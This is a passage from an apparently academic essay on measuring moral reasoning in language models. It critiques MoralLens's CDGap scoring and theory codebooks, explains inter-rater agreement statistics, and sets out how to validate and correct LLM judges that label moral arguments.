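The topic made a bigger difference than the order. With reasoning first, the age and gender vignettes differed by 0.51, while the two orders differed by 0.18 overall. Samway and colleagues suggest that people usually discuss age in terms of life expectancy and gender in terms of discrimination. If so, a model's overall CDGap depends heavily on which vignettes the researchers include.

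Group size had a similar effect. Rationales were more deontological when the groups were equal in size than when they were unequal, and this difference was larger in models that scored higher on MMLU, a general test of knowledge. CDGap had no significant relationship with MMLU scores across all vignettes, so the pattern does not appear in the average.

Samway and colleagues also compared six models trained to reason at length with similar models that had no such training. CDGap was 0.03 to 0.34 higher for five of the six reasoning models and slightly lower for the sixth, DeepSeek-R1. By contrast, CDGap fell when models reasoned before giving a verdict. Yet in both comparisons, more reasoning was associated with saving the larger group more often. The researchers also found no strong correlation between CDGap and saving the larger group. A high CDGap is therefore a poor guide to whether a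 model will save the most people.

### Checking the judge

To check the judge, two graduate students in machine learning labelled responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. About 85% of the judge's labels matched the students' (precision 0.845), and the judge found about 86% of the labels the students had given (recall 0.859). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.820. This is good performance for a task with 16 overlapping categories, but the check was small. One student labelled 64 responses and the other labelled only eight of those, so the agreement between them (a kappa of 0.808) is based on eight responses.

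All of these responses came from the condition where models reason first. Nobody checked the judge on post-hoc explanations, which are half of the study's main comparison. If the judge tends to find more consequentialist rationales in short, confident explanations, some of the 0.18 difference comes from the judge. The scores also ignore label order, which CDGap depends on.

At least one published example looks like a clear mistake. A model choosing whether to save five men or five homeless people wrote that a random choice would be fairest, but that it might be marginally better to pick the group with higher social standing. It then chose to save the homeless people. The judge recorded the reason as "Save the Underprivileged", which appears nowhere in the model's text.

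### Moving a rationale to the other theory

Even if a judge identified every rationale correctly, the codebook might still place some under the wrong theory. MoralLens defines "Save the Vulnerable" as giving priority to whoever is more vulnerable, and classes it as deontological. But some consequentialists would give the same rationale, because they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

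"Max Past Contribution" has the opposite problem. It gives priority to people who have contributed more to society, and MoralLens classes it as consequentialist. But saving someone now can't change what they have already done, so this looks like a claim about what people deserve. A consequentialist would need a further reason, for example that rewarding contributions encourages more of them.

Suppose a judge finds 100 rationales in a model's answers, and each counts equally:

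- **Classed as consequentialist:** number of lives 30, future contribution 10, past contribution 5.
- **Classed as deontological:** protecting the vulnerable 25, equality 20, retribution 10.

| | Consequentialist | Deontological | CDGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classification | 45 | 55 | −0.10 |
| "Vulnerable" moved | 70 | 30 | +0.40 |
| "Vulnerable" and "past contribution" moved | 65 | 35 | +0.30 |

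The model's label changes from slightly deontological to clearly consequentialist, although its answers are the same. Even if two raters agreed on all 100 rationales, their agreement wouldn't reveal this problem, because the researchers decide which theory each rationale belongs to before anyone rates an answer.

Moving a rationale from one theory to the other changes CDGap by twice the rationale's share of the total, so moving "vulnerable", with a share of 25%, changes it by 0.50. If the rationale is equally common in two conditions, the difference in CDGap between them stays the same. But if it made up 25% of the rationales before a verdict and 15% after it, moving it would raise the first CDGap by 0.50 and the second by 0.30. That 0.20 discrepancy would be enough to cancel the difference that Samway and colleagues found. They could show whether this happens by publishing the counts for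 each rationale in each condition.

MoralLens classes equality and protecting the vulnerable as deontological. Neuman and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice, associating care and fairness with consequentialism, and loyalty, authority and purity with deontology. When they asked six models to rank these five foundations, every model put care and fairness in the top two places. Neuman and colleagues saw this as a consequentialist emphasis, but a researcher using MoralLens could see a deontological one in the same ranking. Haidt interpreted the results politically, remarking that the models "all lean left."

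Neuman and colleagues interpreted six models' answers to the Heinz dilemma as consequentialist because all six, when pressed, answered that Heinz was justified in stealing the drug. Mistral's reason was the greatest good for the greatest number, but Claude's was that the right to life takes precedence over property rights, and Perplexity's was that Heinz acted out of compassion. A rater who considered these explanations could reasonably have labelled the three answers utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based, respectively.

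Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by coding considerations first and reporting those counts. If they also want totals for each theory, they should publish the rule that assigns considerations to theories, then repeat the calculation under any other rule a competent philosopher might defend. They could also leave out disputed considerations. Without "vulnerable", the invented example has 45 consequentialist rationales and 30 deontological ones, which gives a CDGap of +0.20.

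### Mixed and empty answers

An LLM judge asked to choose a single theory will nearly always choose one. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, the judge could choose one of five frameworks or "none", and only 0.7% of the explanations received no framework. The paper takes this as a sign that models generally produce reasoning with an identifiable framework. But the judge had no option for mixed reasoning, so an explanation that drew equally on three frameworks would still have counted as identifiable. The paper also acknowledges that its definition of contractarianism stresses fairness, whereas the philosopher David Gauthier's version starts from rational self-interest. The theory label could therefore be misleading even when an explanation fits the paper's definition.

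A catch-all category can be just as misleading. Hota and Jokinen's "conflict" tag covers uncertainty, legal caution and failure to engage with the moral problem. In one justification with this tag, the model recommended silence about the embezzler without expressing any doubt, because breaking a confidentiality agreement has legal consequences and silence respects professional integrity. Counting such answers as signs of moral uncertainty would make the model look more hesitant than it is.

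Refusals need their own category too. Samway and colleagues prompted each model up to ten times until it gave a reason and a decision in the right format. This is sensible for comparing rationales, but the final data then include only cases where the model eventually gave a decision. Researchers should also record the first response and, if it was unusable, note whether it was a refusal or a formatting error.

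### A codebook for the doctor's answer

The short codebook below is for advice like the advice the doctor received. Each code describes a consideration, and each near-miss is a sentence that a rater might easily put under the wrong code.

| Code | Use it if the text says that | Near-miss |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Someone promised something, owes something or has a right to it | "Patients stop trusting doctors who break promises." Code as outcome. |
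| Outcome | An action will leave people better or worse off, or affect something useful such as trust | "You owe it to her to prevent this." Code as duty. |
| Care | A particular person needs something, or a relationship needs protecting | "A caring doctor would talk to him first." Code as character. |
| Character | A good, honest or kind person would act this way | "He is frightened and needs your patience." Code as care. |
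| Fairness | People in similar positions should get similar treatment | "She has a right to know." Code as duty. |
| Other | There is a moral reason that fits no code above | "This is a very difficult situation." Not a reason, so leave it uncoded. |

Raters then follow six rules:

1. Highlight the words that give each reason, and don't use the same words for two codes.
2. Treat neighbouring reasons as separate unless the text connects them, for example with "because".
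3. Record whether each reason supports the verdict, opposes it or is set aside.
4. Name a deciding code if all the reasons have the same code, or if the text says which reason outweighs the others.
5. If the reasons have different codes and the text doesn't say which one decides, write "mixed". Use "undecided" if the text discusses reasons but reaches no verdict, "no reason given" for a bare verdict, and "refusal" if the model declines to answer.
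6. Add a theory label only if the text states the theory's central claim, for example that only the total effect on everyone's well-being matters.

The promise (point 1) is a duty that opposes warning the partner. The loss of trust in doctors (point 2) is an outcome that also opposes it. The two are coded as separate reasons, since nothing in the answer bases the promise's importance on trust. The harm to the partner (point 3) is an outcome that supports the warning. The caring doctor (point 4) is coded as character and supports talking to the patient first. Point 5 is the verdict. No reason is given as decisive, so the answer is coded as mixed and gets no theory label.

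The rater who called the answer deontological and the one who called it utilitarian could both accept this coding. Each can keep their interpretation, but under the codebook they can't record it as something stated in the text. A drawback is that "mixed" may be the most common result, especially for models that list considerations without ranking them. Researchers would then learn which considerations a model raises, but much less about how it weighs them.

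If the model had instead ended with "If he refuses, warn her, because the danger to her outweighs your promise and the damage to trust," the deciding code would change to outcome. The answer still wouldn't get the label "utilitarian", because Ross, who thought that promises matter in themselves but can be outweighed, could have written the same sentence.

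## Measuring whether raters agree

Two raters who follow the same codebook will still label some answers differently. The simplest measure of their agreement is the percentage of answers they label the same way, but this can make their labels look more reliable than they are. For example, two people who called almost every answer deontological without reading it would agree almost every time.

### Cohen's kappa

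Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the raters would match if each used the labels as often as before but assigned them at random. Suppose two raters decide whether each of 100 answers is deontological:

| | Rater B: deontological | Rater B: not |
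|---|---|---|
| Rater A: deontological | 80 | 8 |
| Rater A: not | 8 | 4 |

1. They agree on 80 + 4 answers, so observed agreement is 0.84.
2. Each rater says "deontological" 88 times and "not" 12 times. By chance, both would say "deontological" for 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774 of the answers and "not" for 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014, so expected agreement is about 0.789.
3. Kappa is (0.84 − 0.789) ÷ (1 − 0.789), or about 0.24.

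Now suppose both raters say "deontological" for 42 answers and "not" for another 42, and disagree on the remaining 16 as before. Each rater uses each label 50 times, so expected agreement falls to 0.50. Kappa rises to 0.34 ÷ 0.50 = 0.68, nearly three times its previous value, even though the raters disagree just as often.

Kappa can also rise when raters differ in a consistent direction. If rater A says "deontological" and rater B says "not" in all 16 disagreements in the first set of answers, A uses the label 96 times and B 80 times. This lowers expected agreement to 0.776 and raises kappa to 0.29, even though A has a looser standard than B.

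### When one label is much more common

The gap between 0.24 and 0.68 is known as the prevalence effect. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that the effect becomes noticeable once the more common label exceeds about 60%. If raters agree on 84% of items and their disagreements split evenly, kappa is 0.67 when 60% of the labels are "deontological", 0.50 at 80% and −0.09 at 92%, where the raters never both choose "not".

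*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives a real case in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%). Kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of the 53 agreements were yeses. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the agreements were 27 yeses and 26 noes, kappa rose to 0.77.

Some researchers therefore distrust a low kappa on lopsided data. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures, because a near-universal "no" can lower kappa even when judges usually match. That is sensible, but the low kappa is also informative. In the first example, rater B agreed with only four of rater A's 12 "not" labels, so a researcher could not rely on either rater to find the few answers that weren't deontological.

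Two alternatives to kappa set expected agreement differently. PABAK, used earlier for the moral foundations corpora, always sets it at 0.5 for a yes-or-no label. Gwet's AC1 sets it at 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the overall share of either label, so expected agreement falls as the labels become more lopsided.

| Shared labels ("deontological" / "not") | Cohen's kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
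| 80 / 4 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| 42 / 42 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

AC1 is higher for the first pair of raters than for the second, although the first pair is much worse at identifying the rarer label. In *Multi-Label Agreement*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) simulated raters who ignored the items and assigned each label at random with a probability of 20%. AC1 averaged 0.53 and PABAK 0.36, while a kappa-type statistic stayed close to zero. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main statistic in advance, so that researchers can't calculate several and report the most flattering one.

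### More raters and several labels

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. For each answer, it takes the share of rater pairs that agree. If two raters say "care" and one says "virtue", one of the three pairs agrees, so the answer scores 1/3. The observed agreement is the average of these scores, and the expected agreement comes from all the raters' pooled labels.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

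α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing ratings and can treat some disagreements as worse than others. This weighting suits Kohlberg's ordered stages better than theory labels. Artstein and Poesio argue in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that weighted statistics like alpha may suit many labelling tasks better than kappa but are even harder to interpret.

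For two raters with complete data, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) describes them as equivalent. When all 16 disagreements go in the same direction, kappa is 0.29 but alpha is 0.25, because alpha pools the two raters' labels.

When raters can assign several codes to an answer, the measure of agreement needs to give credit for partial matches. Jaccard overlap is the number of codes that both raters used, divided by the number that at least one of them used. Suppose one rater finds duty, outcome and character in the doctor's answer, and another finds duty, outcome and care. They share two codes out of four, so the overlap is 0.50. If the second rater had found only duty and outcome, the overlap would be two out of three, or 0.67. The overlap can therefore fall below 1 because one rater listed fewer codes, even if the raters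 don't contradict each other. A variant called MASI lowers the score for partial matches further, but by less when one rater's list contains all of the other's codes.

Hamming agreement also counts raters as agreeing on codes that neither of them used. With the six codes in the doctor's codebook, the first pair agree on duty, outcome, fairness and "other", or 4 out of 6 (0.67). Adding ten irrelevant codes that neither rater used would raise this to 14 out of 16 (0.88). Menzner and Leidner compare this to people who may disagree about whether the rabbit-duck drawing shows a rabbit or a duck, but who all agree that it shows no other animals.

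None of these overlap measures corrects for chance. In Menzner and Leidner's simulation, random raters had an average MASI score of 0.35 when each label applied 20% of the time and 0.79 when it applied 80% of the time. Corrected scores, however, depend on how chance is estimated. In their worked example, three people marked four news sentences for 31 kinds of bias. Hamming agreement was 91%, but three ways of estimating chance gave corrected figures of 0.23, 0.83 and 0.90. The annotators had never used 20 of the 31 labels. Removing those labels left the 0.23 unchanged but cut the other two figures to 0.52 and 0.65.

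Raters can also disagree about where one reason ends and another begins. Suppose one rater highlights points 1 to 4 of the doctor's answer as four reasons, while the other highlights points 1 and 2 together as one reason and points 3 and 4 separately. Only the highlights for points 3 and 4 match exactly. The F1 score, which James describes as a common choice for highlighted text, is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of highlights, which here is 4 ÷ 7 = 0.57. If the researcher compared codes only where the highlights matched, the two raters could agree perfectly, and the results would not show their main disagreement about this answer.

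### How much agreement is enough

Researchers often translate kappa into words. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* sets out two common versions:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | (none) |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | Almost perfect | Very good |

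These bands are conventions. One of our invented pairs of raters would fall in the "fair" band and the other in the "substantial" band, although both disagreed on 16 answers in 100. James notes that researchers don't universally accept the thresholds, and Menzner and Leidner consider them particularly inappropriate when items can have several labels. In the news example, the annotators used labels so rarely that AC1 would have been at least 0.83, which is "very good" in the table, however badly they disagreed.

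How much agreement a study needs depends on what it will do with the labels. A researcher comparing the average answers of two models can tolerate a fair amount of random error by collecting more answers, provided the errors don't favour one model. Someone who wants to label a single answer needs higher agreement, because there are no other answers to average over.

Small samples make the bands even less useful. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.24 is about 0 to 0.5, so the true value could be anything from "slight" to "moderate". The interval for the kappa of 0.68 is 0.54 to 0.82. The kappa for the two students who checked the MoralLens judge was at the edge of "almost perfect", but it was based on only eight responses.

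### Agreement on verdicts and on principles

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* measures agreement on verdicts and on the reasons for them. The researchers selected 500 items from ETHICS, a set of moral questions, 100 each on commonsense morality, deontology, justice, utilitarianism and virtue. Three people from a pool of five judged each item, as did seven language models.

The human annotators agreed well on verdicts. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.755. Since every verdict was a choice between two options, all three annotators must have agreed on about 82% of the items. They agreed much less on the principles behind their verdicts. In the table, the frontier models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, and the open models are four smaller ones.

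| | People with people | People with models | Frontier models with each other | Open models with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind commonsense verdicts (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 | 0.566 |
| Principles behind deontology verdicts (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 | 0.297 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails (pairwise agreement) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| Justice reasons (pairwise agreement) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.573 |

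Some of the overlap on principles is due to chance. On the commonsense items, harm made up 41.3% of the principles that people chose and respectfulness 18.4%. Two people who each picked a single principle at random, at the observed rates, would have an average overlap of at least 0.22. The observed overlap of 0.420 is clearly higher, but less impressive than it would be if chance agreement were zero. Annotators named commonsense principles only when they judged an action wrong, and the paper doesn't explain how pairs were scored when only one annotator judged it wrong.

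The frontier models agreed with each other far more than people agreed with models, though the "people with models" column pools all seven models, so it isn't exact for the frontier ones. The overlap between a person and a model was 0.350 on the commonsense principles, compared with 0.420 between two people, and the gap on the deontology principles was only 0.03. On this evidence, models matched a typical person almost as well as another person did.

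The reasons people and models chose are better evidence of a systematic difference. In the deontology items, someone offers an excuse for not doing something, and the annotator decides whether it is reasonable and why. People most often classified the excuse as irrelevant (37.9%), while frontier models most often classified it as morally wrong (57.0%). In one item, a driver says they don't have to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected this excuse, but two of the people marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Both descriptions are accurate, so a rule about which one to record might remove much of this disagreement.

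The paper's kappa values also need careful interpretation. Frontier models scored 0.849 to 0.857 against the human majority verdict, compared with 0.755 among the people themselves, but raw agreement was about 88% in both cases. These kappa values imply that the agreement expected by chance was about 22% for the models and about 51% for the people. The calculation for the models probably pooled the answer options from different domains, as though someone asked to choose between A and B might have answered "unreasonable". With expected agreement of 51%, the best model's kappa would be about 0.77.

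These results are only indirect evidence about theory labels. The principles resemble Ross's duties, so two people who both choose "harm" haven't agreed that an argument is utilitarian. The researchers collected written reasons for the utilitarianism and virtue items but didn't code them, so we don't know how well people would have agreed about those. The annotators were also giving their own reasons, whereas a rater identifies the reasons in somebody else's text. Two annotators may therefore have differed because of their moral views rather than a flaw in the codebook. Raters labelling a finished answer could do better than 0.420, especially if the answer states its reasons plainly.

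### Dividing 100 points between theories

A rater who doesn't want to choose a single theory could divide points between several. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* applied this method to four-step answers that GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B gave to 1,200 scenarios. An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-120B, divided 100 points between five theories at each step, and the theory with the most points counted as dominant. The dominant theory changed in 55% to 58% of transitions between steps. Only 16% to 18% of answers kept the same dominant theory throughout.

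The scores aren't pure noise, because if all five theories were equally likely to be dominant at random, the dominant theory would change 80% of the time. But the prompt probably caused some of the changes. It told the models to identify the moral issue, consider intentions and context, look at the situation from multiple perspectives, and reach a judgment. Discussing intentions sounds like virtue ethics, and discussing everyone affected sounds like utilitarianism. All three models scored highest on utilitarianism at the third step, and the researchers acknowledge that their wording may have contributed.

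The margins were also small. The theory with the highest average score at each step received only 23.5 to 28.7 points, where an even split would give each theory 20. Averages can hide clear winners in individual answers if different theories win in different answers, but the published examples suggest that many of those margins were narrow too. Across 68 steps in those examples, the top theories tied 11 times, and the winner led by five points or fewer another 29 times.

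One example concerns a cashier whose co-worker wants to chat while he serves a customer. These are the judge's scores for Qwen's answer:

| Step | Kantian | Utilitarian | Virtue | Justifiable to everyone | Mutual advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 45 | 30 | 15 | 5 | 5 |

The paper classifies this answer as unstable, meaning that the dominant theory changed at every transition. That is true only if the tie at step 2 is counted as Kantian. If it is counted as utilitarian, the dominant theory changes once instead of three times. If the judge had moved just three points from the utilitarian to the Kantian theory at steps 1 and 3, and the tie were counted as Kantian, the Kantian theory would have led throughout and the answer would have been classified as completely stable.

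The judge did much better on clear cases. When the researchers told models to reason only as utilitarians, Kantians or virtue ethicists, the judge gave the most points to the intended theory in about 96% to 98% of steps. It can evidently recognize a theory when a model sticks to it, but its five-point distinctions may still be unreliable when an answer mixes several theories. The scores also depended on the choice of categories. With a second list that included care ethics, the theory with the highest average score changed in 3 of the 12 combinations of model and step.

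### Comparing the judge with people

Three trained annotators checked a sample of the judge's work. The main result was an average cosine similarity of 0.859 between their scores and the judge's. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of scores have identical proportions. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' scores for each theory, adding up the products, and dividing the total by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared scores.

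Suppose a person gives the five theories (40, 30, 20, 10, 0) and the judge gives them (20, 30, 40, 10, 0). The person thinks the first theory is dominant and the judge thinks the third is:

- The products add up to 800 + 900 + 800 + 100 + 0 = 2,600.
- Each list has a length of √3,000, so the two lengths multiply to 3,000.
- The similarity is 2,600 ÷ 3,000 = 0.867.

This is slightly higher than the study's average, even though the two raters would assign different theory labels.

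A rater who gave every theory 20 points without reading anything would also score well, with an average similarity of about 0.89 to the judge's scores for those 68 published steps. These steps may not be typical of the ones the annotators scored, so 0.89 isn't a precise benchmark. But 0.859 is clearly weak evidence that people and the judge agreed about which theory was dominant. The useful figure, how often they put the same theory first, is missing.

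Each annotator scored 30 items per task, including 20 that overlapped so that the researchers could compare annotators. The paper names Krippendorff's alpha or an intraclass correlation as the measure of agreement among annotators but reports no value for either.

For the other two tasks, the annotators and the judge disagreed badly. The annotators considered 94.4% of the changes between theories logically justified, and the paper presents this as support for its method. The judge's average score for justified changes was about 0.19 out of 1, and that figure is inflated because answers with no changes automatically scored 1. Without those answers, the average is roughly 0.01 to 0.03, so the judge rated almost none of the changes as justified.

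The last task was to rate the coherence of whole answers from 0 to 100:

| Answers | People | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant theory throughout | 81.2 | 83.4 |
| Left a theory and returned to it | 81.3 | 58.3 |
| Changed often among several theories | 81.2 | 47.5 |

The judge's instructions included examples in which changing theories lowered the coherence score. The annotators had the same examples and explicit guidance that several changes should reduce the rating, yet they rated all three groups alike. They may have found the mixed answers perfectly coherent, or given every fluent answer a score of about 80. Agreement figures for individual answers might have helped distinguish between these explanations.

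The paper also proposes a measure of consistency based mainly on how rarely the dominant theory changes, and reports that it correlates at 0.715 with the judge's coherence ratings. But the judge was instructed to penalize such changes, so some correlation was almost guaranteed, and it isn't independent evidence that the measure captures good reasoning.

### Probes and persuasion

The researchers also tried to predict the judge's five scores using linear probes, simple formulas applied to the numbers that Llama or Qwen computes at one layer. At the best layer, the probe's error was 22.6% lower for Llama and 13.8% lower for Qwen than if it had always predicted the average scores. By step 4, the probes correctly predicted the judge's dominant theory 63% of the time for Llama and 67% for Qwen.

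The models' internal activity therefore contains some information about how the judge will score their text. But the probes were trained on the judge's scores, so their success doesn't show that those scores are correct. If the judge mistook every mention of harm for utilitarianism, a probe could predict its scores by detecting mentions of harm. The paper also interprets the results of applying each model's probe to the other model as partial evidence of shared moral representations, but the error in both directions was 0.182, worse than the 0.159 from predicting the average.

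A persuasion experiment offers better evidence that the changes in dominant theory are meaningful. The researchers tried to talk models out of their verdicts by appealing to consequences, experts or emotions. Models reversed 88.3% of verdicts when the reasoning had been unstable and 68.3% when it had been stable, with 60 cases in each group. Most of the difference came from appeals to consequences, which succeeded in 80% of unstable cases and 40% of stable ones. Harder scenarios might explain the difference, since they could produce both more varied reasoning and less settled verdicts. Stability was not significantly related to whether the original verdicts matched the benchmark's answers.

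### What a study should report

No single number is enough to judge a set of theory labels. Menzner and Leidner and James both give advice on reporting, and most of the following list adapts it to moral reasoning:

1. **Describe the rating process.** Give the number of answers and raters, how many answers each rater labelled, and whether the raters worked independently. Calculate agreement before they discuss or change their labels.
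2. **Publish the counts.** For two raters and one label per answer, a table showing every combination of labels lets readers calculate whichever statistic they prefer.
3. **Report each label separately.** Show how often raters used it and how well they agreed on it. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking the kappa for each category, because an overall figure can hide a problem with one of them.
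4. **Choose the main statistic in advance.** Explain how it estimates chance agreement, and report raw agreement and a confidence interval beside it.
5. **Keep the full list of labels.** Don't drop the unused ones afterwards because doing so improves the result.
6. **Measure each decision.** With the doctor's codebook, that means separate figures for dividing the text into reasons, coding them, and deciding which reason settles the verdict.
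7. **Compare overlap and similarity scores with a simple baseline,** such as a rater who always gives the same answer. If raters divide points, also report how often they put the same theory first, how large its lead was, and how ties were broken.

Researchers should also publish each rater's labels instead of only the majority vote. James points out that disagreement can come from a vague codebook or an ambiguous text. If raters keep confusing care with character across hundreds of answers, the researcher should rewrite the definitions. But better definitions may not help if raters disagree only about whether the loss of trust explains the doctor's promise, because the answer leaves that unclear.

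## Using a language model as the rater

People can code a few hundred answers by hand, but Samway and colleagues had more than 425,000 to label. Most studies now use an LLM judge, because it is fast and cheap. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label text for social science. Of the 85 that recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, 48 did not address how to validate the model's labels.

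### Setting up a judge

A judge needs the same codebook as a human rater. To code the doctor's answer, a researcher would put the six codes, the near-misses, the rules and the answer into a prompt and ask for a fixed format, such as a list of quotations with one code each. The prompt should not reveal which model wrote the answer, since the judge could rely on that instead of the text.

The researcher also sets the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. Baumann and colleagues set it to 0 to make their labels repeatable. But a model at temperature 0 will tend to repeat its mistakes too, so running it twice with the same prompt is a weak test of reliability. A better test is to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the codes or the phrasing of the instructions, and see how many labels change.

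Finally, trained people code a random sample of the answers without seeing the judge's labels. The sample should cover every model and condition that the study compares. If researchers use some of these answers to improve the judge's prompt, they should keep the rest for a final test, because the prompt will look better on the answers used to improve it.

### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

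Researchers can compare a judge with itself, with other judges or with trained people. These comparisons measure different things, so a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

| Comparison | What disagreement can reveal | What perfect agreement can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, several runs | Labels that depend on chance or on the prompt's wording | A mistake the judge makes every time |
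| Several judges | Labels that depend on which judge the researcher chose | A mistake the judges share |
| A judge and trained people | Labels that differ from how people apply the codebook | A mistake the people share, or a bad codebook |

A judge might code the loss of trust in doctors (point 2) as a duty because the sentence contains the word "promise". It might make this error in every run, and a judge from another company might make it too. People applying the codebook would code the loss of trust as an outcome, and only comparing the judge's codes with theirs would expose the error.

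Studies often report only the easier comparisons, as *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* did for its Kohlberg-stage judges. Agreement between judges also probably makes them look better than they are, because frontier models' moral principles overlapped with each other's far more than with people's.

Comparing a model judge with people also requires a baseline: how often two trained raters agree with each other. A judge that matches a trained rater on 80% of answers is doing well if two trained raters also match on 80%, but badly if they match on 95%.

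### How a judge's mistakes distort the results

Two error rates matter for a yes-or-no label such as "deontological". Sensitivity is the share of truly deontological answers that the judge labels deontological. Specificity is the share of the other answers that it correctly leaves unlabelled. Take a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, and two invented models:

| | True share | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Reported share |
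|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 0.20 × 0.85 = 17% | 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% | 25% |
| Model B | 60% | 0.60 × 0.85 = 51% | 0.40 × 0.10 = 4% | 55% |

The judge's estimate is too high for the low share and too low for the high one, so a real gap of 40 points is measured as 30, though the models are still in the right order.

Errors distort the comparison more when the judge makes more mistakes on one model's style. Suppose Model C is also deontological 20% of the time, but often writes "you owe it to her" when it is arguing from outcomes. If this lowers the judge's specificity to 0.80 on Model C's answers, the reported share is 17% + 16% = 33%, compared with 25% for Model A, even though the true shares are the same. Collecting more answers wouldn't remove this false gap and would only make it look more statistically certain.

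Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For Model A, this gives (0.25 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.15 ÷ 0.75, or 20%.

The formula requires a judge that does better than chance and a human-coded sample from which to estimate both error rates. It still works if the label is more common in that sample than in the main study, which would bias several rival corrections, but the judge's error rates must be the same in both. If a researcher pooled equal numbers of human-coded answers from Models A and C, the estimated specificity would be 0.85. The "corrected" shares would then be 14% and 26%, so the correction would widen the false gap from 8 points to 11.

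The researcher therefore needs separate error rates for each model. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a method that uses human labels to reduce a judge's errors group by group, and warns that it may not protect groups missing from those labels. A model added to a study later would need its own human-coded answers.

Small human samples also leave a lot of uncertainty. If the judge labels 1,000 of Model A's answers and people code 200 others, half of them deontological, the 95% interval from Lee and colleagues' method runs from about 11% to 27%. By the same paper's formulas, having people code 200 random answers and ignoring the judge would be more precise for both Model A and Model B. Using the judge would become slightly more precise for Model B if it labelled more than about 3,500 answers, but never for Model A. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where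 people vote for the better of two responses, and none was accurate enough to beat human coding alone, although one judge was on a different benchmark.

All of this assumes that the human label is correct. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. One rater called the doctor's answer deontological and the other called it utilitarian, and they had no procedure for settling the disagreement, so there is no true label against which to count the judge's errors. A correction based on one of those raters would estimate only how often that rater would have said "deontological".

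### Wrong conclusions from model labels

Baumann and colleagues measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 labelling tasks in published social science, using five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each set of model labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

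Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%. Random labels would do so about 53% of the time. The researchers call these errors "LLM hacking", whether or not they are deliberate.

The 31% is the average of two error rates, which are how often the model labels produced a difference that the human labels didn't show and how often they missed or reversed one that the human labels did show. It doesn't mean that a third of published findings are false. A result also counts as wrong if it only just crosses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Errors were most common near that threshold, but they remained substantial even when the evidence looked strong.

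In one task, some labels with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. A few errors can cause this if they fall mostly on one of the groups being compared, as they did for Model C. The risk of wrong conclusions was no lower on tasks where human raters agreed more.

By choosing among models and prompts, researchers could get a significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. Limiting the choice to the seven best models reduced this to 70%. Researchers should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, and report every combination they tried.

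None of the tasks involved ethical theories, and developers have since replaced all the models with better ones, so the rates may not carry over. But the riskiest tasks included labelling a text's political ideology and the way it frames an issue. These seem closer to labelling by ethical theory than the safest task, detecting humour, does.

The study also tested ways of using a human-coded subsample. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the rate of false differences was about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to between 30% and 38%. Two statistical corrections brought it back down, but they increased the rate of missed real differences by up to 60 percentage points. On average, analysing 1,000 human labels alone did better than every method that used a model, though it still gave the wrong answer about 20% of the time. The corrections are worth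 using mainly when a false discovery would be worse than a missed one.

### MoReBench

A judge's task is easier if it only has to check whether an answer makes a specific point. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, using 23,018 criteria that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 scenarios. The AI advises a person in some scenarios and has to act itself in others.

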